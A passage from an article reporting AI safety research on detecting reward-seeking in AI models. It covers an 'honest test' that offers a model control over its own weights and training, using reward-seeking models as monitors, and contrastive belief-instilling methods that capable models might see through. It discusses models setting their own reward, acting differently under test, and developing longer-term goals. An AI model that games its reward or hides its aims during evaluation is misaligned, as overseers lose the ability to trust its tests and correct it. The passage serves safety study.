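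Redwood Research proposes a more direct experiment, which it calls an honest test. Developers would truthfully offer an AI full control over its weights and training in an isolated environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cared only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if nobody would deploy it afterwards. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. It has reason not to, because developers could interrupt it and train against whatever it did.

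Mallen expects developers to notice this kind of AI before it becomes dangerous, because it has little reason to pass up reward now. It might even make a useful monitor, since it would have no reason to protect another copy of itself if it earned reward for reporting misbehaviour. He worries more about how developers will respond. If they train against the visible signs, they may get an AI that wants to be deployed, or one with longer-term goals, and either would have a reason to refuse the reward during the test.

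The contrastive method may also become less reliable as models improve. In a comment on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers wrote that more capable models might recognize invented documents as false, and that developers could probably train even current models to detect them. In their summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers recommend testing checkpoints during training as well as finished models.
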